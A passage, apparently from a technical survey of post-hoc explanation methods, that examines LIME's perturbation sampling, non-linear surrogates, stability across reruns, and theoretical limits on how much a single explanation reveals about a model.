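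Unrealistic perturbations can make LIME rank the wrong input as most important. Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, trained a neural network on points along a spiral. Given a point's two coordinates, the network had to predict the length of the spiral up to that point, and it did so almost perfectly on test data. At the point (0, 8) the spiral runs nearly parallel to the x₁ axis, so the length grows by about one unit for each unit by which x₁ falls, while x₂ barely changes. LIME nevertheless ranked x₂ as more important. Most of its perturbations were off the spiral, where there was no training data to constrain the network's outputs. When Botari and colleagues instead fitted a linear surrogate to perturbations that resembled the training data, it ranked x₁ first, with the correct sign.

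Whether LIME was wrong here depends on what the user wants to know. The network does respond to off-spiral points as LIME recorded, so such points suit an engineer studying how it handles corrupted data, but not someone who wants to understand its predictions for real points. Burger makes the same distinction, and asks only that people say which inputs they mean. Realistic perturbations have two drawbacks. They require a sample of the data, whereas LIME for text or images needs only the instance and the black box, and they make it harder to separate correlated inputs. If radius and perimeter always move together, realistic perturbations cannot reveal which of them the model uses.

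### Non-linear surrogates

When a straight line can't follow the black box, one option is to fit a surrogate that can bend. Shrestha and colleagues propose HF-LIME, which changes LIME in two ways. It draws perturbations directly from a ball around the instance, instead of drawing them widely and weighting them afterwards. It also builds the surrogate from hinge functions, such as max(0, d − 50), which is zero up to 50 mg and then rises in a straight line. Adding several hinges together lets the surrogate change slope wherever needed to fit the data.

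Across five datasets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's error (the square root of the average squared disagreement) was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. Much of this gain came from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same kind of ball but keeps the linear surrogate, had an error 47% below LIME's, and the hinges removed about a third of what was left. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, the hinges slightly increased the error, from 0.228 for LEMON to 0.287 for HF-LIME, compared with 0.985 for LIME. So a user can get a large part of the improvement with LEMON and keep the short list of coefficients.

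The comparison also favours LEMON and HF-LIME over LIME, because Shrestha and colleagues drew their test inputs from the same ball that those two methods use for fitting, while LIME had learned from a different set of perturbations. LIME's error of 0.985 is a sign of this mismatch. The model's outputs are probabilities, so a constant prediction of 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5, and LIME's surrogate must have been giving values far outside the range from 0 to 1. The result is still relevant to anyone who wants to know about the inputs in the ball.

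In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) replace LIME's linear surrogate with a tree. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbations, then convert it into a small neural network with the same structure, in which each yes/no split becomes a gradual transition. They train this network further to match the black box. They tested the method on eight datasets, with a large neural network as the black box, and measured fidelity with R², where higher is better. Five of the results show how much fidelity varied.

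| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree fit the model better than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets. On California Housing it improved the fit from poor to very good, though an ordinary tree achieved most of that gain. On Ames Housing the linear surrogate was clearly the best of the three, so more flexible surrogates don't always fit better. The neural tree also takes more computing time, and its explanations vary more from run to run on some datasets.

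A non-linear surrogate can be easier to understand than a linear one. The best fit to the dose curve with two hinges at 50 mg is "98% at 50 mg, minus one percentage point for every milligram above or below". Its average squared error over the whole range is 0.0014, compared with 0.022 for the best straight line. It overstates the peak by eight percentage points, but a doctor who read it would know where the peak is.

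In HF-LIME, Shrestha and colleagues instead produce a list of features by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that involve the same input into one contribution. If they simply add the coefficients, the dose gets −2 percentage points per milligram, and the explanation loses the peak that the surrogate found. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos likewise reduce their tree to one number per feature when they measure how consistent its explanations are. In both cases the surrogate is closer to the black box, but a reader of the list learns no more about the shape of the relationship.

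Showing the whole surrogate would avoid this, but the explanation would be longer and harder to understand. Hinges can be multiplied together to represent interactions, and a reader would have to work out where each product is zero. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say that people can still follow an instance from the root of the neural tree to a leaf and read off the rules. Those rules are exact for an ordinary tree, but with gradual splits an instance goes partly down both branches. At the setting they use, before the further training, an input 0.2 above a split's threshold produces a signal of about 0.2, where an ordinary tree would produce 1. Several leaves then contribute to the output, so no single path explains it. Both teams call their surrogates interpretable, but they tested only how well the surrogates match the black box and how consistent they are, and did not test them with readers.

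## Whether the same instance gets the same explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the perturbations by their proximity to the instance. If so, two runs on the same prediction should produce nearly the same list of features. Researchers have tested this many times since, and the results depend on the data, the settings and what changes between the two runs.

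To test whether LIME's explanations are consistent, someone may rerun it with the same settings, so that only the random perturbations differ. They may instead change a setting, such as the kernel width, or the whole procedure for making perturbations. Or they may explain a slightly different instance, such as the same patient with a temperature 0.1 degrees higher. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call consistency across reruns "stability" and consistency across neighbouring instances "regularity", but many papers use "stability" for both.

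Drawing more perturbations reduces only the differences between reruns. *What does LIME really see in images?* proves for images, as Garreau and von Luxburg did for tabular data, that each coefficient approaches a fixed value as the number of perturbations grows. The random error around that value shrinks with the square root of the number of perturbations, so using four times as many halves the error. A different kernel width or a different instance can change the value itself, and drawing more perturbations does not remove that change.

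### Differences between reruns

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports that when LIME was applied repeatedly to images, the patches were coloured differently from one run to the next. Visani, Chesani and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations of Machine Learning predictions*, got more consistent explanations for a credit-risk model trained on data from several Italian lenders. They show three runs each for one predicted good payer and one predicted bad payer, and the explanations hardly differ except in the exact size of the coefficients. They warn that explanations become unstable when tabular data has a great many variables or correlated ones.

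In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one tumour, using a random forest that classifies tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. Each run used 1,000 perturbations and listed five features. The explanations varied, and only three features appeared consistently.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured how much LIME's explanations changed between runs under easier conditions, with 5,000 perturbations and only 12 features. The black box was a random forest that predicts from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. For 120 people, the median rank correlation between two LIME runs was 0.944, where 1 means the same order. The top three features were usually the same, so most of the disagreement was further down the list. Kernel SHAP's rankings were even more consistent, at 0.997.

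Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the weighting can itself cause instability, despite the reasonable-sounding 2016 argument that distant perturbations can't disturb the fit much if they barely count. In their analysis, an image with k hidden patches has a weight of exp(−k/σ²). At a kernel width of 0.25, which they give as LIME's default for images, hiding a single patch cuts the weight to about one ten-millionth. LIME typically hides about half the patches. If there are 20, only about one perturbation in 50,000 hides fewer than two, so in a run of 2,000, practically every perturbation has a negligible weight. The penalty in the ridge regression, which is normally too small to matter, then outweighs the data and pulls all the coefficients towards zero, leaving their order largely to chance.

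Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 photographs and compared the top 20 patches from each run. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. The index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbations, so two runs typically shared 11 of their 20 patches. At narrow kernel widths, removing the weights made LIME more stable.

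At wide kernel widths, the weights made little difference to stability. LIME's cosine distance for text also avoids such tiny weights. So LIME may well be fairly robust to sampling noise at such settings, but this is because it hardly discounts distant perturbations, which is the opposite of the reason Ribeiro and colleagues gave.

### Two repairs

S-LIME decides during the run how many perturbations it needs. LIME's Lasso step adds features to the explanation one at a time, each time choosing the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the response that the surrogate doesn't yet account for. If two candidates are almost equally correlated with it, a rerun may choose the other one. S-LIME therefore checks each choice before accepting it:

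1. Draw an initial set of perturbations, say n = 1,000, and query the black box.
2. Find the two candidates with the highest correlations, c₁ and c₂.
3. Accept the leader if c₁ − c₂ > Z·√(2s²/n). Here s² is the variance of the difference between the two candidates' scores across perturbations, and Z sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%). The 2 is there because a rerun would have random error of its own.
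4. If the gap is too small, calculate how many perturbations would make it large enough, draw them, and start again.
5. Stop when the list has K features or the number of perturbations reaches a maximum.

Suppose "sneeze" leads "headache" by 0.02, but the test requires a lead of 0.04. The required lead is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of perturbations, so S-LIME needs four times as many perturbations to halve it. S-LIME needs a maximum number of perturbations because if two features matter exactly equally, no number will separate them.

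Zhou and colleagues compared 20 runs of each method on the tumour and on a hospital patient. For the patient, the black box was a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, so LIME had 600 inputs to choose from. The table gives the average Jaccard index between runs for the top feature, the top two, and so on.

| Features compared | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
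|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

For the tumour, LIME always found the same top two features but often swapped their order. For the sepsis patient, two runs named the same top feature only 37% of the time, so a doctor who looked at one run would have learned very little about which feature mattered most. S-LIME removed nearly all of this variation, but it could use up to 10,000 perturbations for the tumour and 100,000 for the patient, while LIME had 1,000 for each. LIME might also have done much better with the larger number. The advantage of S-LIME is that the user doesn't have to guess how many perturbations to use.

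Tan and colleagues' repair, GLIME-Binomial, keeps LIME's target but samples more efficiently. LIME draws perturbations from everywhere and then discounts most of them. GLIME-Binomial builds the weights into the draw:

1. For each patch, toss a biased coin that leaves the patch visible with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). This is 73% at a kernel width of 1 and 98% at 0.5.
2. Query the black box with the resulting images.
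3. Fit the linear surrogate, counting every image equally.

GLIME-Binomial samples perturbations close to the original often, whereas LIME samples them rarely and gives them heavy weight. Tan and colleagues prove that the coefficients from both methods converge to the same values. They also prove an upper limit on how many perturbations each method needs. The limit grows exponentially with the number of patches for LIME, but only as the fifth power of that number for GLIME-Binomial.

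They report that a few hundred perturbations are enough for stable explanations, even at a width of 0.25. That result is hard to interpret because, by their own formula, the chance of hiding any given patch would be only about one in nine million. Almost every perturbed image would be identical to the original, so runs would agree without containing any information about the black box. The results at larger widths are better evidence, and GLIME-Binomial also needed fewer perturbations than LIME to reach the same stability there.

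Both repairs deal only with random sampling. Zhou and colleagues leave the choice of settings to the user. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) also says that GLIME and similar methods improve stability but "do not eliminate instability".

### Different data preparation and different samplers

Some choices that affect an explanation come before LIME runs. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) that routine data preparation, such as grouping ages into ranges, can change which features SHAP ranks as important. Someone could use data preparation in this way to hide discrimination.

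Patel tested whether the same applies to LIME. Patel kept the random forest fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before passing it to the forest. Patel tried three, five and ten ranges, each drawn in two ways, making six versions. LIME's coefficient for age changed by clearly more than rerun noise only in the two versions with three ranges, which were very broad. In the other four, someone comparing a single run before and after the change couldn't have distinguished its effect from chance. Kernel SHAP's changes exceeded its own rerun noise in all six versions, partly because its results vary much less between reruns. Patel recommends that anyone who says a setting alters an explanation also report how much the explanation changes when only the random draw changes.

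Burger made this comparison for LIME's sampling procedure in the third of three experiments on surrogates. The data were again US census records, with six features: age, weekly working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. Burger split the records into training and test sets in ten different ways and chose 25 people each time, 250 in all. The black box was a random forest with 100 trees.

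For each person, Burger resampled whole records from the 150 most similar training records to make a set of 1,500. The surrogate fitted to this set was the reference. A second procedure drew another 1,500 from the same 150 records. Three more shuffled the values of the numerical features, the categorical features or all features between records in the reference set. This kept each feature's values but broke the links between features. The last procedure was LIME's own sampler. All six used LIME's proximity weights and ridge regression, with the bins turned off. Burger then compared each surrogate with the forest on the 50 most similar people in the test set.

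| Sampling procedure | Top feature differs from reference | Average distance from reference coefficients | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | – | 0.0064 |
| Plain redraw | 8.0% | 0.019 | 0.0064 |
| Numerical features shuffled | 16.4% | 0.052 | 0.0064 |
| Categorical features shuffled | 17.6% | 0.048 | 0.0066 |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.060 | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.247 | 0.0172 |

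In the plain redraw, rerun noise alone changed the top feature for one person in twelve. Shuffling all the features changed it for one in five, although the surrogates imitated the forest almost equally well. The shuffled versions were slightly more accurate than the reference at the person's own record.

Correlated features can lead to different explanations of the same instance. Nearly every man whose relationship is "husband" also has the marital status "married". One surrogate might give "married" a coefficient of 0.3 and "husband" zero, while another gives each 0.15. They produce the same output for almost all real men, so testing them on those men's records can't show which is better. But they differ on which feature matters most, and on what the forest would do if only one of the two entries changed.

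With LIME's own sampler, the top feature differed from the reference's 90% of the time, more than the 83% expected from picking one of the six features at random. The surrogate's squared error was also 2.7 times as large, and 18% of its outputs for similar people were below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Burger stresses that LIME's sampler differs from the others in several ways at once. It draws from a wider range of people and ignores the links between features, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible. The test also favours the other five procedures, because their perturbations, like the test records, came from similar real people. The 90% therefore means that the top feature depends heavily on whether "near this person" refers to similar people or to whatever LIME's sampler produces, not that nine in ten LIME explanations are wrong.

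### Explanations of similar instances

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. An explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly the same nearby, and a reader who wants to use it to predict the model's behaviour needs it to. They measured this with

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

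where E(x) is the list of coefficients for instance x, and the maximum is over all instances x′ within a small distance of x. A high value means that a small change to the instance can produce a large change in the explanation.

LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. In another test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a little noise to a picture of a handwritten digit. The network's probability for the digit barely changed, but LIME's explanation changed a lot. Some of this change may have come from LIME's random perturbations. Two runs with different perturbations will differ slightly even on identical pictures, and dividing that difference by a very small distance gives a large L.

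It is also not obvious that nearby inputs should get the same explanation. In the drug-dose model, a little more of the drug helps a patient on 49 mg and harms a patient on 51 mg, so an explanation that gives the slope has to change sign between them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs an explanation that leaves it out. The LIME paper's criterion concerns the model's response, so it is closer to the debugging purpose. But it doesn't justify explanations that change when the response doesn't, as LIME's do when an input crosses the edge of a bin.

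For C-LIME, the version without bins, Agarwal and colleagues prove that L is at most M/(2σ), where M is the steepest slope of the black box and σ is the width of the bell curve that generates the perturbations. If a model's predicted chance of recovery never changes by more than 2 percentage points per milligram, and σ is 10 mg, then the slopes that C-LIME reports for two patients 1 mg apart can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points per milligram, given enough perturbations to remove rerun noise. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove a similar connection between smooth models and stable explanations for SHAP and several other methods.

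The stability of LIME's explanations depends partly on the model being explained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) compared LIME's explanations of several tree-based models on business data such as loan and staff records. Random forests consistently had the most stable explanations, and LightGBM, a method that adds up the outputs of many small trees, had the least stable.

In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) measured the stability of explanations for 18 neural networks, three for each of six datasets. They added a little noise to each instance and compared the top five features before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.878 for LIME, 0.903 for GLIME, and between 0.901 and 0.932 for four versions of their own method. ABLE looks for the boundary where the prediction changes. It starts from points near the instance, pushes each one just far enough to change the prediction,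 then pushes it back across, and fits a surrogate to the resulting pairs.

LIME's high average includes easy cases and one very low score. One dataset has only six features, so any two lists of five share at least four, and lists drawn at random would score 0.72 on average. LIME scored only 0.311 for a network trained to predict types of forest cover, where there are 54 features to choose from. GLIME did no better there, at 0.273.

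### The argument from instability

Zhou and colleagues say that if repeated runs give different results, this calls the usefulness of the explanation into question. One can spell out the reasoning as an argument that LIME fails its own demand for qualitative understanding:

1. LIME can produce two explanations of the same prediction that give an input opposite signs or rank the inputs differently.
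2. Two such explanations can't both be right.
3. A reader who sees only one of them can't tell whether it is the right one.
4. So the reader doesn't understand how the inputs relate to the response.

The experiments show that two explanations of the same prediction can differ, but not that such differences are common. They were rare in Patel's top three features and very common for the sepsis patient. Differences between the explanations for two neighbouring patients don't count, because they concern two different predictions.

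Whether both explanations can be right depends on why they differ. When two reruns give an input opposite signs, both estimate the same value, so at most one has the right sign. A reader should conclude that LIME hasn't yet determined the sign, and draw more perturbations. If the reruns rank two tied inputs in opposite orders, both rankings are wrong.

When the settings differ, Burger replies that neither set of coefficients is "automatically incorrect", because each may describe a different aspect of a non-linear model. The "not bad" example supports this, since the positive and negative coefficients of "bad" were both correct. They were different averages of the same four scores, so their opposite signs do not contradict each other.

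This reply doesn't work for a surrogate that fits badly on the inputs the reader cares about, and in Burger's experiment LIME's own sampler produced surrogates that fitted similar people much worse. It also doesn't apply if the black box is linear and binning is turned off, since each input then has only one slope to find. It partly applies to the case of "married" and "husband". Both surrogates are right about nearly all real men, but they can't both be right about what happens when only the marital status changes, which anyone who can query the forest can test by changing that entry.

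The reply also defends the explanation better than it helps the reader. LIME shows the doctor a list of inputs with signs and numbers, but not the kernel width or the sampler. Someone who reads that "bad" counts in favour of a review will probably take this as a fact about the model. The number may be a correct average over one neighbourhood, but the reader doesn't know which one, and another would give a different sign. So the third step of the argument holds in a modified form, namely that the reader can't tell which question the explanation answers.

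The reader can still learn something from an unstable explanation, because instability usually affects only some parts of it. Two runs on the tumour might rank the same two measurements highest but in a different order, and the reader would still know which inputs were most relevant. A reader who sees several runs can keep the parts they have in common.

Galinkin (*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, 2022) goes further and concludes that relying on LIME, SHAP or SmoothGrad may be worse than not using them at all. Instability alone doesn't establish this, but Galinkin also relies on evidence that people tend to accept explanations even when they are wrong, which would make an unstable explanation more dangerous than none.

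### Explanations that are consistently wrong

Fixing the seed of the random number generator makes LIME use the same perturbations and return the same explanation on every rerun, but the explanation is no more accurate than before. A variant called DLIME removes the randomness by fitting the surrogate to a cluster of real training records instead. Its explanations are also the same every time, but Tan and colleagues caution that they may not approximate the black box well near the instance.

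More perturbations don't help either if LIME converges on a misleading value, such as the zero that it gave income in the loan example.

Khadka and colleagues found that LIME's explanations can be stable even when its surrogate models fit the network poorly. For two of their networks, one predicting credit defaults and one identifying poisonous mushrooms, LIME's top five features never changed when they added noise to the instance. Yet the surrogates' R² was only 0.385 and 0.394, so they missed most of the variation in the network's output. Across all 18 networks, GLIME was somewhat more stable than LIME, but both had an average R² of 0.502. Explanations can also be more accurate but less stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on two kinds of simple model for which the correct explanation was known, and LIME's explanations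 were the most accurate of the three but the least robust.

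## How much one explanation reveals about a model

An explanation can match the black box and stay the same on every rerun, yet add nothing to what the reader already knew. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine whether explaining a prediction tells the reader more about the model's output for other inputs than the prediction alone does. They conclude that explanations from gradients, SHAP and several other methods do not, unless the reader already knows that the model is fairly simple.

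### Models that fit the same explanation

Readers usually know something about a model in advance, for example that it is a decision tree with at most three levels. Let F be the set of all models that fit this knowledge, f the black box, x₀ the instance and E(f, x₀) the explanation. The prediction narrows F to the models that give the instance the same output:

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}.

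The explanation narrows it further, to the models that would also have received the same explanation:

F_explain = {g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}.

Almost any explanation rules out some model, so Günther and colleagues ask for more. Draw a random sample S of n other inputs, and consider every list of n outputs that a model in F_predict could give for them. The explanation is *informative* if, for some samples, it makes at least one of these lists impossible. In symbols,

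P(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0,

where |S means that only the outputs on S count, ⊊ means "is strictly smaller than", and P is the probability over random samples. (An earlier version of the paper instead compared how well the two sets of models could fit random labels.)

Suppose a doctor knows that a model's output is a straight-line function of the dose, and sees that it predicts 82% at 30 mg. Infinitely many lines pass through that point. If an explanation also gives her the slope, only one line fits, and she can work out the prediction for every other dose.

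Suppose the doctor asks why the model predicts 82% and is told that its output for this patient is 82%. Günther and colleagues use this tautology, E(f, x₀) = f(x₀), to show that faithfulness isn't enough. The answer depends on the model, applies to this patient and contains no error. But every model in F_predict would get the same explanation, so the doctor can't rule out any of them.

A decision tree's slope at an instance reveals very little about the tree. The tree's output is constant between splits, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the slope is zero rules out only trees with a split exactly at the instance. Moving such a split slightly produces a tree that fits the explanation and gives every patient in the sample the same prediction as before.

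### The theorem on gradients

Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere. This applies even to neural networks, where a gradient looks more useful because the slope usually varies from place to place.

The drug-dose model shows why. At 30 mg it predicts 82%, and its slope is +0.8 percentage points per milligram. Take a rival model that also predicts 82% at 30 mg but falls by half a point for every extra milligram, so that it predicts 72% at 50 mg, where the original predicts 90%. The reported slope seems to rule out the rival, but a tiny repair brings it back:

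1. Pick any finite sample of patients on other doses, and find the dose closest to 30 mg. Say it is 30.1 mg.
2. Within 0.001 mg of 30 mg, replace the rival's output with the original's.
3. Join the two curves smoothly before reaching 29.9 mg on one side and 30.1 mg on the other.
4. Leave the rival as it was everywhere else.

The repaired rival has a slope of +0.8 at 30 mg, so it fits the explanation. Its predictions for the patients in the sample are unchanged, including 72% at 50 mg. The same repair works for any differentiable rival, so the slope doesn't rule out any list of predictions for those patients. This holds for a larger sample too, though the repair has to be smaller.

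Knowing how steep the model can get doesn't help. Where the join begins, the two curves are only about 0.001 percentage points apart, so the join needs hardly any extra steepness. But it does need the slope to swing from +0.8 to about −0.5 within a tenth of a milligram. The theorem's positive half excludes such swings. If the reader knows a limit on the gradient and also a limit β on how fast it changes, the gradient is informative. Every model g that fits the explanation must then satisfy

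|g(x) − g(x₀) − ∇g(x₀)·(x − x₀)| ≤ (β/2)‖x − x₀‖²,

where ∇g(x₀) is the gradient at the instance. The left side is the error a reader makes by extending the slope in a straight line, and the right side limits it.

In the dose model, the slope changes by 0.04 percentage points per milligram with each additional milligram. A doctor who knew that the slope never changes faster than this could conclude from the prediction and slope at 30 mg that the model predicts between 88% and 92% at 40 mg. For 90 mg, she could conclude only that it predicts at least 58%. So an informative explanation may reveal little about distant inputs, and the theorem guarantees only that the explanation rules something out.

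A developer can supply the missing knowledge by reporting both the gradient and a distance r within which the gradient changes no faster than a stated rate. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is then informative even if the reader otherwise knows only a limit on the model's steepness. They see a parallel in image classification, where the gradients of ordinary models often look like noise, but people can frequently interpret the gradients of models trained to withstand small changes to the input.

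Their results for other methods also depend on whether the explanation guarantees anything about a whole region. Anchors, the rules that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed after LIME, are an example. If a rule holds for 95% of the cases it covers, a sufficiently deep tree can make every covered case in any finite sample an exception. If the rule holds without exception, the reader knows the category of every case it covers, so the explanation is informative.

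### How far the theorem reaches LIME

Günther and colleagues list LIME among the methods that approximate the gradient. This is reasonable for a linear black box, where Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the slopes, by a factor that depends on the bins. But none of Günther and colleagues' theorems or proofs deals with LIME. They extend their negative results on gradients only to explanations derivable from the gradient at the instance.

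The gradient at one point doesn't determine default LIME's coefficients. The original dose model and the repaired rival have the same slope at 30 mg, but with doses spread evenly from 0 to 100 mg, LIME gives the range from 25 to 50 mg a coefficient of +0.17 for the original and +0.08 for the rival. The repair changes the model over only a fifth of a milligram, which makes almost no difference to an average over a whole bin. C-LIME, the version without bins, averages the gradient over a neighbourhood, as Agarwal and colleagues proved, so the gradient at one point doesn't determine its coefficients either.

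The same conclusion holds for LIME, for a different reason, when the reader knows very little about the model. LIME uses only the black box's responses to perturbed inputs, 5,000 by default. A very deep tree, or an arbitrary differentiable function, can match any finite number of responses and still output anything for other inputs. One run of LIME therefore doesn't rule out any list of predictions for a sample of other patients. The few explanations that SP-LIME selects don't change this, because they also use a finite number of responses.

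Drawing infinitely many perturbations wouldn't help either. SHAP also averages over a wide region, and Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth even with exact averages. They change a tree's output in tiny boxes around the sampled patients, then compensate in an unused area so that the averages stay the same. The same method works on LIME's averages if one compensates in a few more areas.

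However, LIME needs less outside knowledge than the gradient does. A limit on how steeply the output can change makes LIME's average informative, though it wasn't enough for the gradient. Suppose a doctor suspects that the model predicts 82% whatever the dose, and she gets 82% at every dose she checks, 1 mg apart. If she knows that the output never changes by more than 2 percentage points per milligram, it can't differ from 82% by more than one point between those doses, and LIME's coefficient can't exceed 0.02. If sampling noise is small, a reported coefficient of +0.17 is incompatible with these outputs.

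LIME also works better than the gradient for models that follow a straight line except for small, rapid ripples. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative for such models, because it may reflect only the ripple at that point. LIME averages over a wide neighbourhood, which makes its explanations less local but mostly cancels out the ripples. If the ripples are never higher than one percentage point, they can change a default coefficient for a single feature by at most two percentage points.

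The framework covers only tables of numbers. Deleting words from a short text produces a limited number of versions, so an explanation can reveal a lot about the text and still mislead. In the "not bad" example, when all four versions count equally, the coefficients are +0.30 for "not" and −0.20 for "bad". Subtracting both from the score of 0.8 correctly gives 0.7 for the review with neither word. Subtracting only the coefficient of "bad" gives 1.0, but deleting that word actually lowers the score to 0.6. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

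### Guessing the direction of an effect

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) sets a more specific task. A user sees each feature's attribution, which is the number a method assigns to it, and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near the instance, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls.

The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output over some reference data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately flexible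 models such as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading these attributions guarantees better results than random guessing. A rule for reading them may work well on many models, but it will fail on others.

For example, if dose is the only feature in the dose model, a complete method must give the dose of a patient on 30 mg an attribution of about +9 percentage points, the prediction of 82% minus the average of 73%. A patient on 70 mg has the same prediction and so gets the same +9. Yet a slightly higher dose raises the first patient's predicted chance of recovery and lowers the second's. The general proof works by fixing any behaviour for the model near the instance, then adjusting the model further away until the average produces the desired attribution. The user's error here is right around the instance, whereas Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees only that there is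 an error somewhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that LIME isn't complete and linear in their sense, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But the same adjustment works on default LIME for tables. Someone could leave a model unchanged between 29 and 31 mg and still change its LIME coefficient by altering its output elsewhere in the bin. So a reader can't rely on the coefficient's sign to judge whether one more milligram raises or lowers the prediction, unless she knows more about the model.

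Bilodeau and colleagues tested a more local version of LIME, with no bins and 100 perturbations drawn from a bell curve centred on the instance. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well LIME and several other methods could show whether increasing a feature, by up to a tenth of its range, would raise the output. They also tested how well the methods could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simpler, which fits the theory. However, a user can't tell in advance whether a method will work on a particular model.

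They also prove that the gradient can always show whether a feature matters for small enough changes. This doesn't contradict Günther and colleagues, because the gradient alone doesn't show how small the changes must be. In the repaired rival, the limit was about a thousandth of a milligram.

Another impossibility result, from Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), applies directly to LIME. It concerns recourse, meaning changes that would get someone the decision they want. Suppose a model accepts applicants whose value for some input is below 40 or above 60. Someone at 45 should lower the value, and someone at 55 should raise it. If the attribution changes gradually between the two, it has to pass through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no advice even though a change in either direction could work. If it jumps, two almost identical applicants get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues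 prove that no method giving a single attribution can always support recourse and also change gradually, and their counterexamples include LIME. One way to avoid this problem is to give an applicant several attributions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail even on very simple models, not just the complex ones covered by the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. A single group of correlated features is enough to make a method that scores each feature separately fail. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead, which would suit "not bad" better than a separate score for each word.

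### Certainty, debugging and legal decisions

This definition of informativeness is very strict. Even a million further predictions would be uninformative to a reader who thought the model might be any differentiable function, because the model's output for the next patient could still be anything. People still learn from test data because they think it unlikely that a model would behave so erratically. Günther and colleagues acknowledge the issue and hope to extend their framework so that readers can rule out models with high probability instead of certainty. LIME might do better under that standard, because developers don't pick neural networks at random from all differentiable functions.

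The definition also excludes some useful information that LIME can reveal. A clearly non-zero coefficient for a patient's ID number, for example, rules out every model that ignores the ID. This doesn't count as informative, because a flexible model that uses the ID can give any finite sample of patients the same predictions as one that doesn't. But it is what the doctor in the LIME paper needs to know to distrust the prediction. The results therefore do less to undermine the use of explanations for finding relevant inputs than the idea that an explanation lets people predict the model's output elsewhere. Even with a non-zero coefficient, though, the model might respond to the ID only in combinations of values that no real patient has.

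Someone who can query the model may not need an informative explanation. In the newsgroup example, the list of header words only had to suggest a good test, such as trying the classifier on web pages. Günther and colleagues agree that explanations can help with debugging and exploratory work, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm.

If the question is precise enough, the user can also skip the explanation and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark might appear, and a model with a known limit on how quickly its output can change as its inputs change. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which small changes to these pixels affect the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That is four times as many queries as LIME uses by default, and the number needed grows exponentially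 with the number of features.

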